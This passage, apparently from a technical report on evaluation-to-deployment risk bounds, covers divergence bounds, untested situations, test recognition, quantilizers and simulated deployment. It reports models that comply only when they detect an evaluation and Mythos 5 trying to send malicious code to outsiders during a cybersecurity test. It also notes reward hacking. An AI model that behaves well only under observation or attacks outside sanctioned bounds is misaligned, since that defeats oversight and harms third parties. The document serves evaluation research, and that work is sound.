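A response is also a sequence, with one step per token. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, study training systems in which one program generates responses and another, with slightly different token probabilities, computes the updates. In their example, a response has 4,096 tokens and the KL divergence is at most 0.0001 at each. Converting each token's KL limit to TV and then combining them gives a TV limit of practically 1. Adding the KL divergences before converting gives √(0.4096/2) ≈ 0.45. If the programs disagree at only a few tokens,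 the total KL divergence can be much smaller than 4,096 times the per-token maximum. For a total of 0.01, which the paper also uses as an example, the TV limit is 0.07.

The paper is mainly about the error in the objective that training optimises. The classical bound on this error grows as T² and comes to 1,677 in the example. The new bounds are much smaller, between 4.1 and 8.2, but they are also vacuous because the reward in the example never exceeds 1.

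### Harm that adds up over steps

An evaluator can often avoid the divergence between whole sessions. Suppose the harm in a session is the sum of the harms at its steps, and the harm at each step depends only on what happens at that step. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, whether or not the steps are independent, so

$$R_P^{\text{session}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} R_{P,t},$$

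where R_{P,t} is the deployment risk at step t. The evaluator can apply any earlier bound to each step and add the results. If a session counts as a failure when any step fails, the sum is still an upper limit, by the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities.

If the evaluation risk is 0.001 per step and the largest ratio is 4, the deployment risk is at most 0.004 per step, and the probability of at least one failure in ten steps is at most 0.04. This bound is nearly tight, because a model that fails only on a tenth of third-category prompts would fail in 3.9% of deployment sessions with ten independent prompts.

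Researchers in reinforcement learning use the same idea to estimate one policy's performance from data that another policy collected. In *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018) explain that the usual method weights each recorded session by a product of ratios, and that the variance of this product can grow exponentially with the number of steps. They instead weight single steps by comparing how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there.

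One published example has states arranged in a circle, with one policy that mostly moves clockwise and another that mostly moves anticlockwise. If each policy moves in its usual direction 90% of the time, the largest ratio between their probabilities is 9 for one action and 9¹⁰, about 3.5 billion, for a sequence of ten. But both policies visit every state equally often in the long run, so a ratio of at most 9 is enough to compare their average rewards over any number of steps. Comparing policies by their state visits requires a reward that depends only on the current state and action, and researchers usually have to estimate the ratio of the two policies' visits to each state from data. For a language model, the current state may have to include the whole conversation so far, which removes much of the advantage.

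### Harm that depends on the whole history

Bounding the shift at each step does not bound the risk when harm comes from a combination of steps. Suppose that each session has ten prompts and that 1% of prompts, in both evaluation and deployment, ask for one part of a dangerous procedure. The answers are harmful only when all ten are combined. Prompts in an evaluation session are independent, so all ten ask for such a part in one session in 10²⁰. In deployment, 1% of users send only such prompts and the rest send none. The distribution of prompts at each step is the same in both settings, so every single-step divergence is zero. Yet a model that always answers fails in 1% of deployment sessions and almost no evaluation sessions. Detecting this difference requires a divergence between the distributions of whole sessions.

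Single-step limits can also fail because a model's actions affect what it encounters next. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that, in a simple task with many turns, errors in a model's history made further errors more likely. Asking the model to check its own work did not fully solve the problem, but keeping only the most recent turns in its context improved performance considerably. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which reviews these results, adds that the effect also appeared in larger models but disappeared when models reasoned before answering.

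This matters if an evaluator tests each step with a prepared, error-free history. Suppose the model errs 1% of the time at each of ten steps under these conditions. In use, the history at step t contains an earlier error with probability 1 − 0.99^(t−1), which reaches 0.086 at step ten. The evaluation excludes all such histories, so the factor bound is infinite. The additive bound still applies to each step, and adding it up over the session gives

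$$\sum_{t=1}^{10}\Big(0.01 + 1 - 0.99^{\,t-1}\Big) \approx 0.54$$

errors per session, compared with 0.10 in the evaluation. A model that errs at every step after its first error would average 0.53, so the bound is almost exact.

Running complete sessions, with the model's own replies in the history, removes this source of shift. The model's part of the likelihood ratio then cancels, as it does for a single prompt, leaving only the users' part and any differences in the tools or websites the model uses.

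As a result, a long session doesn't always have a large divergence. Suppose the mix of opening messages changes as in the three-category example, but users continue the conversation in the same way. The ratio for the whole session then equals the ratio for its opening message, which is at most 4 however long the session lasts. The ratio grows as B^T only if the distribution of each new message also shifts.

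### Inputs with many dimensions

A single long prompt raises the same problem. If a prompt has 1,000 independent words, each with a likelihood ratio of up to 1.01, the ratio for the whole prompt can reach 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. Keeping it below 4 would require a ratio below about 1.0014 for each word.

*Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) analyses this problem for studies that compare treated and untreated patients. Such studies adjust for patients' characteristics, or *covariates*, and many methods for doing so assume that every kind of patient has a reasonable chance of being in either group. This assumption, called strict overlap, amounts to upper and lower limits on the likelihood ratio between the two groups. The paper proves that when there are many covariates, strict overlap forces the groups to have nearly the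 same average values for most of them, unless the covariates are highly correlated.

An upper limit of B on the ratio w = dP/dQ is enough to derive a version of the result. The chi-squared divergence is at most B − 1, because

$$\chi^2(P\|Q) = \mathbb{E}_Q[w^2]-1 \le B\,\mathbb{E}_Q[w]-1 = B-1.$$

By the earlier chi-squared bound, the average of any quantity h therefore changes by at most √((B − 1)·Var_Q(h)). Now describe each prompt by m yes-or-no features that are uncorrelated under Q, such as whether it contains a given word. Let Δ_k be the change in the frequency of feature k. Choose h to be the sum of the features, each multiplied by its Δ_k. The average of h changes by ΣΔ_k², and its variance is at most ¼ΣΔ_k², since a yes-or-no feature has a variance of at most ¼. Substituting these into the limit and rearranging gives

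$$\sum_{k=1}^{m}\Delta_k^2 \le \frac{B-1}{4}.$$

The right side doesn't depend on m. With B = 4, it is 0.75, so at most 75 features can change in frequency by 10 percentage points or more, whether there are 100 features or a million. With 10,000 features, the average change is at most 0.9 percentage points.

KL divergence leads to a similar conclusion without any condition on correlation. It is at most ln B, and by the chain rule it is the sum of each token's contribution. With B = 4, the divergence for a 1,000-token prompt is at most 1.39 nats, or an average of 0.0014 per token. The same limit applies to an agent's session of 100,000 tokens, so the average there is at most 0.000014 per token.

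For text, a useful limit on the ratio is plausible when a few underlying variables account for the whole shift. D'Amour and colleagues identify this exception for covariates. If the groups differ only in a few covariates, or in an unobserved class to which each patient belongs, overlap in those variables implies overlap in all the others. In the three-category example, the ratio is at most 4 for prompts of any length, as long as the mix of prompts within each category stays the same. A change in style that affects every sentence, such as replacing professional test writers with ordinary users, is much less likely to satisfy the limit, and so is a change in an agent's tools that makes their outputs differ at every step.

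D'Amour and colleagues also note that adjusting for more covariates makes it more plausible that no hidden difference between the groups remains, but makes overlap less plausible. An evaluator who sorts prompts into categories faces a similar trade-off, because categories narrow enough to have a nearly constant failure rate may make the ratio too large to be useful.

Medical studies often drop the cases without overlap, but doing so can leave very few cases. Suppose the best classifier tells evaluation prompts from deployment prompts with 99% accuracy in an equal mixture. D'Amour and colleagues' result implies that at most a tenth of the mixture has a likelihood ratio between 1/9 and 9.

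### Scale without shift

A deployment can produce failures that testing missed even when P and Q are identical. If a model fails once in a million uses, it has a 99.7% chance of passing 3,000 tests, but a billion uses will produce about 1,000 failures. If it passes them all, the rule of three correctly gives an upper limit of 0.001 on the failure rate, but that limit is too high to rule out a large number of failures in deployment.

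The expected number of failures is the sum of the failure probabilities of each use, so the bounds for a single case are enough to bound it. If the largest ratio is B and n tests produce no failures, then with 95% confidence the expected number of failures in N uses is at most 3BN/n. For a billion uses, keeping this bound to 1 takes 3 billion tests without a failure if there is no shift, and 12 billion if B is 4.

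Evaluating one response per prompt can miss failures even on the test prompts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five small models on 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most probable next token. When the researchers instead sampled 10,000 responses to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response.

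Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to forecast such failures from a small evaluation. They estimate the probability p that each evaluation prompt produces the unwanted behaviour, which is informative even if the behaviour never appears in the test. They convert p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and for the ten highest scores they fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extending the line to a share of one in n forecasts the highest score among n deployment prompts.

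In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a harmful output among 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. The largest deployments in the study had about 1,000 times as many prompts as the evaluation. Most of the misuse experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes less compute than measuring the probability of any harmful answer. Jones and colleagues assume throughout that evaluation and deployment prompts come from the same distribution (P = Q), and they caution that the forecasts depend heavily on which ten prompts score highest.

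The forecast can fail even without a shift if some kind of prompt is common enough to appear in deployment but too rare to appear in the evaluation. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* reports forecasts for toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. For all eleven models, the forecast underestimated the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The paper also tests a shift in a game where users try to extract a password from a model. When the evaluation contained only the mildest type of attack and deployment contained the others, the forecast's squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8.

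## Inputs the evaluation never reaches, and models that recognise tests

An evaluation can run for thousands of sessions and still leave out situations that arise in deployment. A coding agent tested only in sandboxes never touches a live customer database. Call the set of untested situations S, and let b be its probability in deployment. The evaluation gives S probability zero, so the likelihood ratio on S and the max-divergence are both infinite.

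### The untested share of deployment

As with the untested prompt type earlier, counting every case in S as a failure gives

$$R_P \le b + B\,R_Q,$$

where B is the largest likelihood ratio outside S. With b = 0.02, R_Q = 0.001 and an otherwise unchanged mix of cases, the limit is 0.021. Further clean tests cannot bring it below 0.02, and an evaluator who knows nothing about b has to assume that it is 1.

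Sometimes b is 1 for a trivial reason. If the model's instructions include the current date, every test session has a date before the release and every deployment session has a later one. No complete session can occur in both settings, so all the bounds are vacuous, even if the date doesn't affect the model's behaviour.

### Two models with the same test results

No cleverer analysis of the test results can remove b from the limit. Liu, in *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions*, explains why with an argument about two models. It has three premises:

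1. The evaluator sees only transcripts from a fixed evaluation and wants to use them to establish that the deployment risk is at most r.
2. Deployment contains a set S that the evaluation never produces.
3. Among the models that the evaluator considers possible, behaviour on S can vary while behaviour everywhere else stays the same.

By the last premise, every safe model has a possible unsafe counterpart that behaves identically in every tested situation and fails throughout S. The two produce each transcript with the same probability, so any rule based on transcripts approves them equally often. A rule that approves the safe model 95% of the time also approves the unsafe one 95% of the time. To approve the unsafe model at most 5% of the time, the evaluator would have to reject the safe one at least 95% of the time.

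The argument also depends on the size of S. If the safe model never fails, the unsafe one has a deployment risk of b, which exceeds the limit only if b is greater than r. For example, a developer who can tolerate one failure in a thousand can accept an untested share of one in a million.

The most disputable premise is that behaviour on S can vary freely. In *Learning Theory*, part of its research agenda, the UK government's AI Security Institute accepts that infinitely many functions can match the same training data and diverge elsewhere. Which of them a model learns depends on its inductive biases, the preferences that come from its architecture, training method and data order. Training may therefore be unlikely to produce the unsafe model, even if such a model is possible. However, the institute also says that most current explanations of failures on unfamiliar inputs were devised afterwards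 and could not have predicted the failures.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents a version of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, that complied perfectly when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation but behaved differently in equivalent contexts without the signal. Santos-Grueiro built the model to do this, so it shows that such models are possible but not how often ordinary training produces one by accident. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves related limits for any evaluator who sees only a model's inputs and outputs, even one who chooses each test after seeing the earlier answers.

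### Situations that tests reach only rarely

If the evaluation reaches S with a small probability ε in each session, more testing does help. By the calculation behind the rule of three, reaching S at least once with probability 1 − η takes about

$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\eta)}{\varepsilon}$$

sessions. When ε is one in a million, a 95% chance takes about 3 million sessions. Liu proves that no other way of analysing the transcripts avoids this cost: any test that detects the unsafe model with a fixed probability needs a number of sessions at least proportional to 1/ε.

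One visit to S exposes a model that always fails there, but a model that fails only sometimes is harder to catch. Suppose S makes up 1% of deployment and the developer can tolerate a deployment risk of 0.001. Even if the model never fails elsewhere, the evaluator must show that it fails on at most a tenth of the cases in S. By the rule of three, this takes about 30 visits to S without a failure. Only one evaluation session in a million reaches S, so the evaluator needs about 30 million sessions. The factor bound gives the same number, because the likelihood ratio on S is 0.01/0.000001 = 10,000.

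### Bridge assumptions

Liu uses the term *bridge assumption* for a premise that connects tested situations to untested ones. Without one, test results can still help find bugs and estimate risk on the distribution the evaluator sampled, but they cannot certify a deployment that goes beyond that distribution.

An evaluator can build a bridge by extending the evaluation until it reaches S. Another option is to restrict how much a model's behaviour can vary. Suppose b is 0.02, the tests support a failure rate of at most 0.001, and deployment outside S has the same mix as the evaluation. If the evaluator can also justify the assumption that the model fails at most ten times as often in S as elsewhere, then

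$$R_P \le 0.98 \times 0.001 + 0.02 \times 0.01 \approx 0.0012.$$

Without the assumption, the limit is 0.021. The three-category example has a similar restriction built in, since the failure rate within each category is the same in both settings.

Liu also allows trusted evidence that doesn't come from behaviour. Santos-Grueiro similarly concludes that evaluators need structural information or signals from inside the model to distinguish between hypotheses that predict the same test results.

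Evaluators often rely on a bridge assumption without stating it. *The limits of black box evaluations*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses deliberately unrealistic examples to argue that evaluations are useful but "require assumptions to support them". According to the essay, readers who feel sure that an example doesn't apply to current models should examine how they know. If they are relying on knowledge of how developers train those models, that knowledge is part of the safety argument and needs its own evidence.

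### Converting recognition accuracy into total variation

A model that recognises tests could behave like Liu's unsafe model, complying in evaluation and failing in use. Researchers measure this ability by showing a model transcripts from both settings and asking which ones are tests. The model's *balanced accuracy* is the average of its accuracy on deployment transcripts and its accuracy on evaluation transcripts. Michel and Näf's lower limit on TV, the sum of these two accuracies minus 1, therefore means that

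$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \frac{1+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)}{2}.$$

The best possible classifier attains this limit, which Srivastava derives in terms of the classifier's error rate, (1 − TV)/2. A balanced accuracy of 90% therefore means that TV is at least 0.8, so the additive bound is at least R_Q + 0.8, which is almost useless however well the model performed in testing.

Many studies instead report the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the area under the model's ROC curve. If a model scores each transcript by how much it resembles a test, the AUC is the probability that a random evaluation transcript scores higher than a random deployment transcript, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect recognition gives 1.

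An AUC also implies a minimum TV. At any cutoff, the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate x by at most TV, so the ROC curve never rises above min{1, x + TV}. The area under that line is the whole unit square minus a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV. Hence

$$\mathrm{AUC} \le 1-\frac{(1-\mathrm{TV})^2}{2} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{TV} \ge 1-\sqrt{2(1-\mathrm{AUC})}.$$

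The AUC alone gives no higher minimum, because the two sides of the inequality are equal when a share TV of both deployment and evaluation transcripts are unmistakable and the rest of the two distributions are identical.

### How well models recognise tests

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, tested twelve models on 413 transcripts from 13 benchmarks and 333 from ordinary use. They asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether its purpose was to complete a practical task or to measure performance. The score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. They chose the questions separately for each model, because questions that worked well for one could perform close to chance for another.

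The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three large developers did better than its predecessors. The table converts some of the results into lower bounds on TV, and then into lower bounds on the balanced accuracy of the best possible classifier.

| Model | AUC | TV is at least | Best balanced accuracy is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.31 | 65% |
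| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 | 0.42 | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.49 | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 77% |

*Large language models often know when they are being evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) introduced the first large benchmark of this ability, with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best of nine models reached an AUC of 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent transcripts, which implies a TV of at least 0.42 and 0.68 respectively. Because the two studies used different transcripts, the rise from 0.83 to 0.89 does not reliably measure progress between 2025 and 2026.

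The minimum TV applies to the researchers' two collections of transcripts, which may differ in ways that a particular evaluation and its deployment do not. In EvalDetectBench, agent sessions make up 44% of the deployment transcripts but only 24% of the evaluation transcripts. A classifier using only this difference would give a minimum TV of about 0.20. The deployment transcripts also contain replies from many models, whereas each model generated its own evaluation transcripts. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that which model wrote the replies accounted for 11% of the variation in scores on deployment transcripts. This source of difference disappears when a developer tests and releases the same model. They also warn that public transcripts are unlikely to match any one developer's traffic.

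Williams and colleagues describe most evaluations as recognisable as tests, and they simulate deployment partly to avoid this problem. But *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) reports scenarios that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real deployment data. This is evidence that those models could not have adjusted their behaviour to the test, though it does not prove that TV is small.

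### How much misbehaviour a test could miss

Balanced accuracy and AUC are both poor guides to how much misbehaviour a model could hide by recognising tests. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever it concludes that it is in deployment. If it correctly identifies 90% of tests and 90% of deployment sessions, its balanced accuracy is 90%, but it misbehaves in 10% of tests, and the evaluator will notice. It would have the same balanced accuracy if it identified every test and 80% of deployment sessions, but it would then pass every test and misbehave in 80% of deployment sessions.

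The relevant quantity is the exact limit g at the measured evaluation risk, and a given AUC leaves it almost undetermined. Two pairs of distributions can both have an AUC of 0.89, even under the best possible classifier:

- Deployment consists entirely of cases like one particular 22% of the evaluation. No case is more than 1/0.22 ≈ 4.5 times as common in deployment, so an evaluation risk of 0.001 limits the deployment risk to 0.0045.
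- In deployment, 78% of cases are of a kind that the evaluation never produces, and the rest match the evaluation. An evaluation risk of 0.001 is then compatible with a deployment risk of 0.78.

To tell these situations apart, researchers would need to report how many deployment transcripts a model identifies while mislabelling almost no tests. That number would still be only a lower limit on g. Measuring a false positive rate as low as 0.001 would take thousands of evaluation transcripts, and EvalDetectBench has 413.

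### Recognition and behaviour in simulated cybersecurity tests

A model's ability to recognise a test matters for safety only if it changes how the model behaves. The UK AI Security Institute examined whether it does after Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software project during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 100 simulated challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

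Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, compared with 0.3% for the later Mythos 5.1 and none for Claude Opus 5.5. But Anthropic's newer models also recognised the exercise as an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of runs and identified the exercise's purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards. The researchers therefore could not determine whether the newer models were better aligned or better at recognising tests. Opus 5.5's result could come from a model that never attacks or from one that refrains only when it suspects a test.

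Some evidence suggests that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. When the institute replayed the original incident in simulation, Opus 5.5 never continued the attack. After reading its reasoning, the researchers thought this might be partly because it more often suspected an alignment test, which generally led models to hold back.

A model that recognises a test can also behave worse in it than in deployment. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it tried to deliver malicious code in 32%. If it attacked because it believed nothing was real, its attack rate in deployment could be lower.

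None of these recognition rates can be converted into a TV distance, because the study had no matching sessions from real use and therefore no false positive rate. A model's written reasoning also gives only a lower limit on recognition because, as Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues point out, a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

### Differences that do not affect the loss

The bounds assume the worst possible pattern of failures. TV counts every difference that a classifier could use, including dates, punctuation and the absence of typing errors, but the failure rate changes only if failures depend on those differences. If the failing cases have an average likelihood ratio of 1, then R_P equals R_Q, even when TV is close to 1. A vacuous bound therefore means only that the evaluation risk and the divergence are not enough to determine whether a model is dangerous.

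The strength of the objection depends on why the model fails. In a post about its alignment team's research agenda, UK AISI notes that standard learning theory treats a model's remaining errors as random draws from the data, whereas the worst case for safety is an advanced model that strategically controls when they occur. There is little reason to expect random arithmetic mistakes to coincide with signs of real use, but a model that pursues a goal its developers would oppose has a reason to limit its misbehaviour to real use. Santos-Grueiro points out that a model's behaviour may also depend on features of a test without any strategy, because the model has overfitted to them, and that the two explanations can't be told apart from within the evaluation.

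To use the objection as part of a guarantee, an evaluator has to show that the loss ignores the differences. Let T(z) be a description of case z that leaves out the features in question, such as the date. Write P_T and Q_T for the distributions of this description in deployment and evaluation. Suppose that, for cases with the same description, the expected loss in deployment exceeds the expected loss in evaluation by at most ζ. Then

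$$R_P \le R_Q + \mathrm{TV}(P_T,Q_T) + \zeta \qquad\text{and}\qquad R_P \le e^{D_\infty(P_T\|Q_T)}\,R_Q + \zeta.$$

Both bounds follow from replacing the deployment loss for each description with the evaluation loss, which lowers R_P by at most ζ, and then applying the earlier bounds. If every session in the three-category example also had a date, the complete sessions would have a TV of 1 and an infinite max-divergence. Without the date, TV is 0.10 and the largest ratio is 4. At R_Q = 0.001, the factor bound is therefore 0.004 + ζ, which is useful if the date changes the failure rate by no more than about one in a thousand.

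An experiment can test this by changing one feature while keeping everything else fixed. Järviniemi and colleagues did something similar with Mythos 5. They took the model's own summary of its earlier work, added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the target was a real person on the real internet, and let the model continue. As they added information, the model more often said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it kept attacking in every run they observed, even with all 16 additions. The additions therefore had no visible effect on its behaviour, though the attack rate was already at its maximum, so the experiment could have revealed a decrease but not an increase. When they also told the model explicitly not to attack, it continued attacking in only 3 of 25 runs.

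For a model that rarely fails in testing, the important experiment is to remove signs of a test and check whether failures increase. The evaluator needs about 3,000 runs without a failure to support a failure rate below 0.001 when those signs are absent. The result covers only the features that the evaluator changed, and the model may still recognise the test from others. Alternatively, if the evaluator can show that the model cannot observe any difference between testing and deployment, Santos-Grueiro's mutual-information bound limits the gap in risk between them without assuming anything about which features affect the loss.

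## Designing an evaluation so that a bound holds

An evaluator who chooses the test cases, or a developer who controls how the system picks its outputs, can guarantee by design an upper limit on the largest likelihood ratio between two distributions. If both distributions are unknown, no one can establish such a limit from samples alone.

### Adding deployment traffic to the tests

Suppose a share λ of the test cases comes at random from deployment traffic, and the rest comes from any other source Q′, such as a set of adversarial prompts. Then

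$$Q = \lambda P + (1-\lambda)Q' \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{dP}{dQ} \le \frac1\lambda,$$

because every case has a Q-probability of at least λ times its P-probability. This holds whatever Q′ is, and nobody has to estimate a density or sort prompts into categories. If n tests produce no failures, the factor bound gives

$$R_P \le \frac1\lambda\cdot\frac3n = \frac{3}{\lambda n}.$$

However, the λn deployment cases had no failures either, and by the rule of three they support the same limit on their own. With 3,000 tests, a tenth of them from deployment, both calculations give a limit of 0.01. Including the other 2,700 tests, which are adversarial prompts, doesn't tighten the limit and can loosen it. If the model fails on 27 of them and on none of the 300 deployment prompts, the mixture gives a limit of about 0.12, while the deployment prompts alone still give 0.01.

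The mixture does help if the evaluator has only an overall score and no record of which cases came from deployment. It also guarantees a weaker bound if an assumed limit on the ratio is wrong. If no case is more than B′ times as common in deployment as in Q′, the largest ratio for the mixture is at most 1/(λ + (1 − λ)/B′). In the three-category example B′ is 4, so replacing a tenth of the tests with deployment traffic lowers the limit to 3.08. After 3,000 clean tests, the deployment risk is at most 0.0031 if the assumptions about categories are right, and at most 0.01 if they are wrong.

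One mixture can also cover several deployments. Suppose five customers each supply a fifth of 15,000 tests, and the model passes them all. Then, with 95% confidence, R_Q is at most 0.0002, and the failure rate is at most 0.001 for every customer and for any blend of their traffic. These limits hold jointly, whereas five separate 95% limits could include at least one error about 23% of the time. However, one failure for any customer would raise the limit for all of them to about 0.0016.

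An evaluator who can sort prompts into categories can do better than 1/λ. If category i never makes up more than a share u_i of deployment, drawing tests in proportion to u_i keeps the ratio between category shares below

$$B = \sum_i u_i.$$

No other allocation guarantees a smaller factor, because each test share must be at least u_i/B and the test shares add up to 1. If the three categories never exceed 0.65, 0.40 and 0.05 of deployment, test shares of 0.591, 0.364 and 0.045 give a factor of 1.1, compared with 5 for the original evaluation. As before, this requires the failure rate within each category to stay the same.

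### Limiting the model's choices

A developer can also control the likelihood ratio by restricting how the deployed system chooses its actions. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule for this called a *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. She was addressing the risk that a system's utility function may omit something its operators care about. For instance, a system that maximises trading profits may find a strategy that crashes the market.

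A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions a human would probably take. It ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction s. Write Q for the trusted distribution and P for the quantilizer's choices. An action above the cut-off has probability P(a) = Q(a)/s, and an action below it has probability zero. The action at the cut-off gets whatever probability remains, which is also at most Q(a)/s, as Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves. The likelihood ratio is therefore at most 1/s, so for any cost c that is never negative, the factor bound gives

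$$\mathbb{E}_P[c] \le \frac{\mathbb{E}_Q[c]}{s}.$$

Sampling from the top tenth therefore multiplies the expected harm by at most 10. This bound holds even if the developer doesn't know what the harm is, which matters because the utility function leaves it out.

No rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected utility than a quantilizer. If the guarantee holds for every cost function, it holds for one that assigns 1 to a single action and 0 to the rest, so no action a can have a probability above Q(a)/s. Under that cap, the best policy gives the highest-utility actions as much probability as possible, which is what a quantilizer does. The worst-case distribution behind the CVaR bound has the same form, with loss in place of utility.

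The guarantee depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. Carey assumes a limit k on the average hidden cost of the demonstrations. If k is 0.001, a quantilizer with s = 0.1 has an average hidden cost of at most 0.01. But if a human's typical action does serious damage one time in 20, the same factor of 10 permits serious damage up to half the time.

Hidden benefits also weaken the guarantee, because they can offset hidden harms in the trusted average. If an action can have a hidden benefit of up to 1 unit, the quantilizer might keep the harmful actions and discard the beneficial ones, and Carey's limit on the net hidden harm rises from 0.01 to about 9. If hidden benefits have no upper limit, the quantilizer has no guarantee. MIRI mentions a related weakness that arises when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

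MIRI adds that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If a system picks from the top tenth at each of ten independent decisions, a particular sequence can become 10¹⁰ times as likely. The factor stays at 10 only for costs that are summed over the decisions.

For a language model, the developer can draw N responses from a tested version and return one of the k highest-scoring at random. On average, N·Q(y) of the draws equal a given response y, and the system returns each draw with probability at most 1/k, so it returns y at most N/k times as often as the tested version does. With N = 100 and k = 10, the factor is 10, the same as for best-of-10 sampling. If prompts are also up to 4 times as likely in deployment as in testing, the combined factor is 40, and 3,000 tests of single responses with no failures give an upper limit of 0.04 on the deployed failure rate.

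Carey tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, a hopping robot was rewarded for leaning forward, but the true goal was to stay up and travel. A system trained to maximise the reward leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers beat the maximisers on all three tasks. On the hopping task, a quantilizer with s = 0.01 also substantially beat plain imitation of the demonstrations, but on the other two, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey built the quantilizers by training networks on the best demonstrations, which only approximates the sampling rule, so the factor of 1/s does not strictly apply to them.

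### Simulating deployment

Developers can also try to make the evaluation distribution resemble deployment as closely as possible. In an OpenAI study from July 2026, Williams and colleagues had new models continue real conversations. The study drew on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. The results don't cover business, API or temporary chats, or any conversation with a file attachment, because the team excluded them. An automatic grader checked the last reply in each conversation for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The team fixed its GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at production results, but it had improved the method after the model's release.

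Across 60 forecasts for three models, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. For disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, while a standard set of difficult prompts did so in 7. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

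The simulated conversations also contained far fewer signs of a test. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional evaluations as tests, but only 5.38% of those from production. By Michel and Näf's formula, the total variation distance between the conventional tests and production was at least 0.935. GPT-5.2 labelled simulated conversations as tests at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of the production rate, so the same classifier gives a lower bound of at most about 0.09 on their distance from production. A better classifier might still find a larger difference.

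Conversations with many tool calls are harder to simulate, because the results depend on files and websites outside the conversation. Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate the tool results in OpenAI's internal coding sessions. At first, a GPT-5.4-based judge mistook the simulated session for the real one in 11.6% of pairs. After they gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool results and read-only access to network services, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

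The method yields an estimate rather than a bound, because nothing limits how far the simulation may differ from deployment. The forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, so, ignoring sampling error, any valid factor B for that simulation would have to be at least 21. Multiplying every forecast by five as a safety margin would still have left this one about four times too low.

The study's audit of production data comes closer to a guarantee. After GPT-5.4's release, the team audited about 700,000 production samples and found no new type of misbehaviour. If the audit catches every type that appears at least ten times, and there are at most ten new types, this result supports, with 95% confidence, the claim that no new type had a rate above 0.003%. This limit doesn't require a measure of divergence between evaluation and deployment because the samples came from deployment itself,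 but it was available only after the release.

### Reweighting the tests and declining to answer

An evaluator who knows how the mix of queries differs between evaluation and deployment can correct for it by reweighting the test results. In the CLINC assistant queries, the out-of-scope share rises from 6.25% in evaluation to 18.18% in deployment. If the mix within each group stays the same, the weight for each query is its group's likelihood ratio, which is 2.91 for out-of-scope queries and 0.87 for the others. The evaluator can instead reproduce the deployment mix by keeping every out-of-scope test and a random 30% of the rest.

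This procedure, called *rejection sampling*, keeps about 34% (1/2.91) of the tests. If the model passes all 3,000 tests, about 1,030 remain and the limit is 0.0029, the same as the factor bound. Reweighting improves on the factor bound when the model fails some tests, because the evaluator can then see whether the failures are in the group that grows.

*Available Guardrails* measures how reweighting affects a *selective predictor*, a system that answers only when its confidence score is high enough. The target was for at least 90% of its answers to be correct. When out-of-scope queries rose to 30% of traffic, only 75.3% of answers were correct at the old confidence threshold. Reweighting with the exact traffic shares raised accuracy to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of queries. With estimated shares, it answered 68.7% of queries, and 86.7% of those answers were correct, below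 the target.

Reweighting fails when the right answer to the same question changes, as when a bank revises its overdraft rules. The researchers simulated this by turning some confident, correct answers into errors while leaving the queries, and therefore the weights, unchanged. When they changed 5% of outcomes, newly labelled data restored accuracy to 91.3%, but the system answered only about half of the queries. At 10%, no threshold passed the test and the system declined every query.

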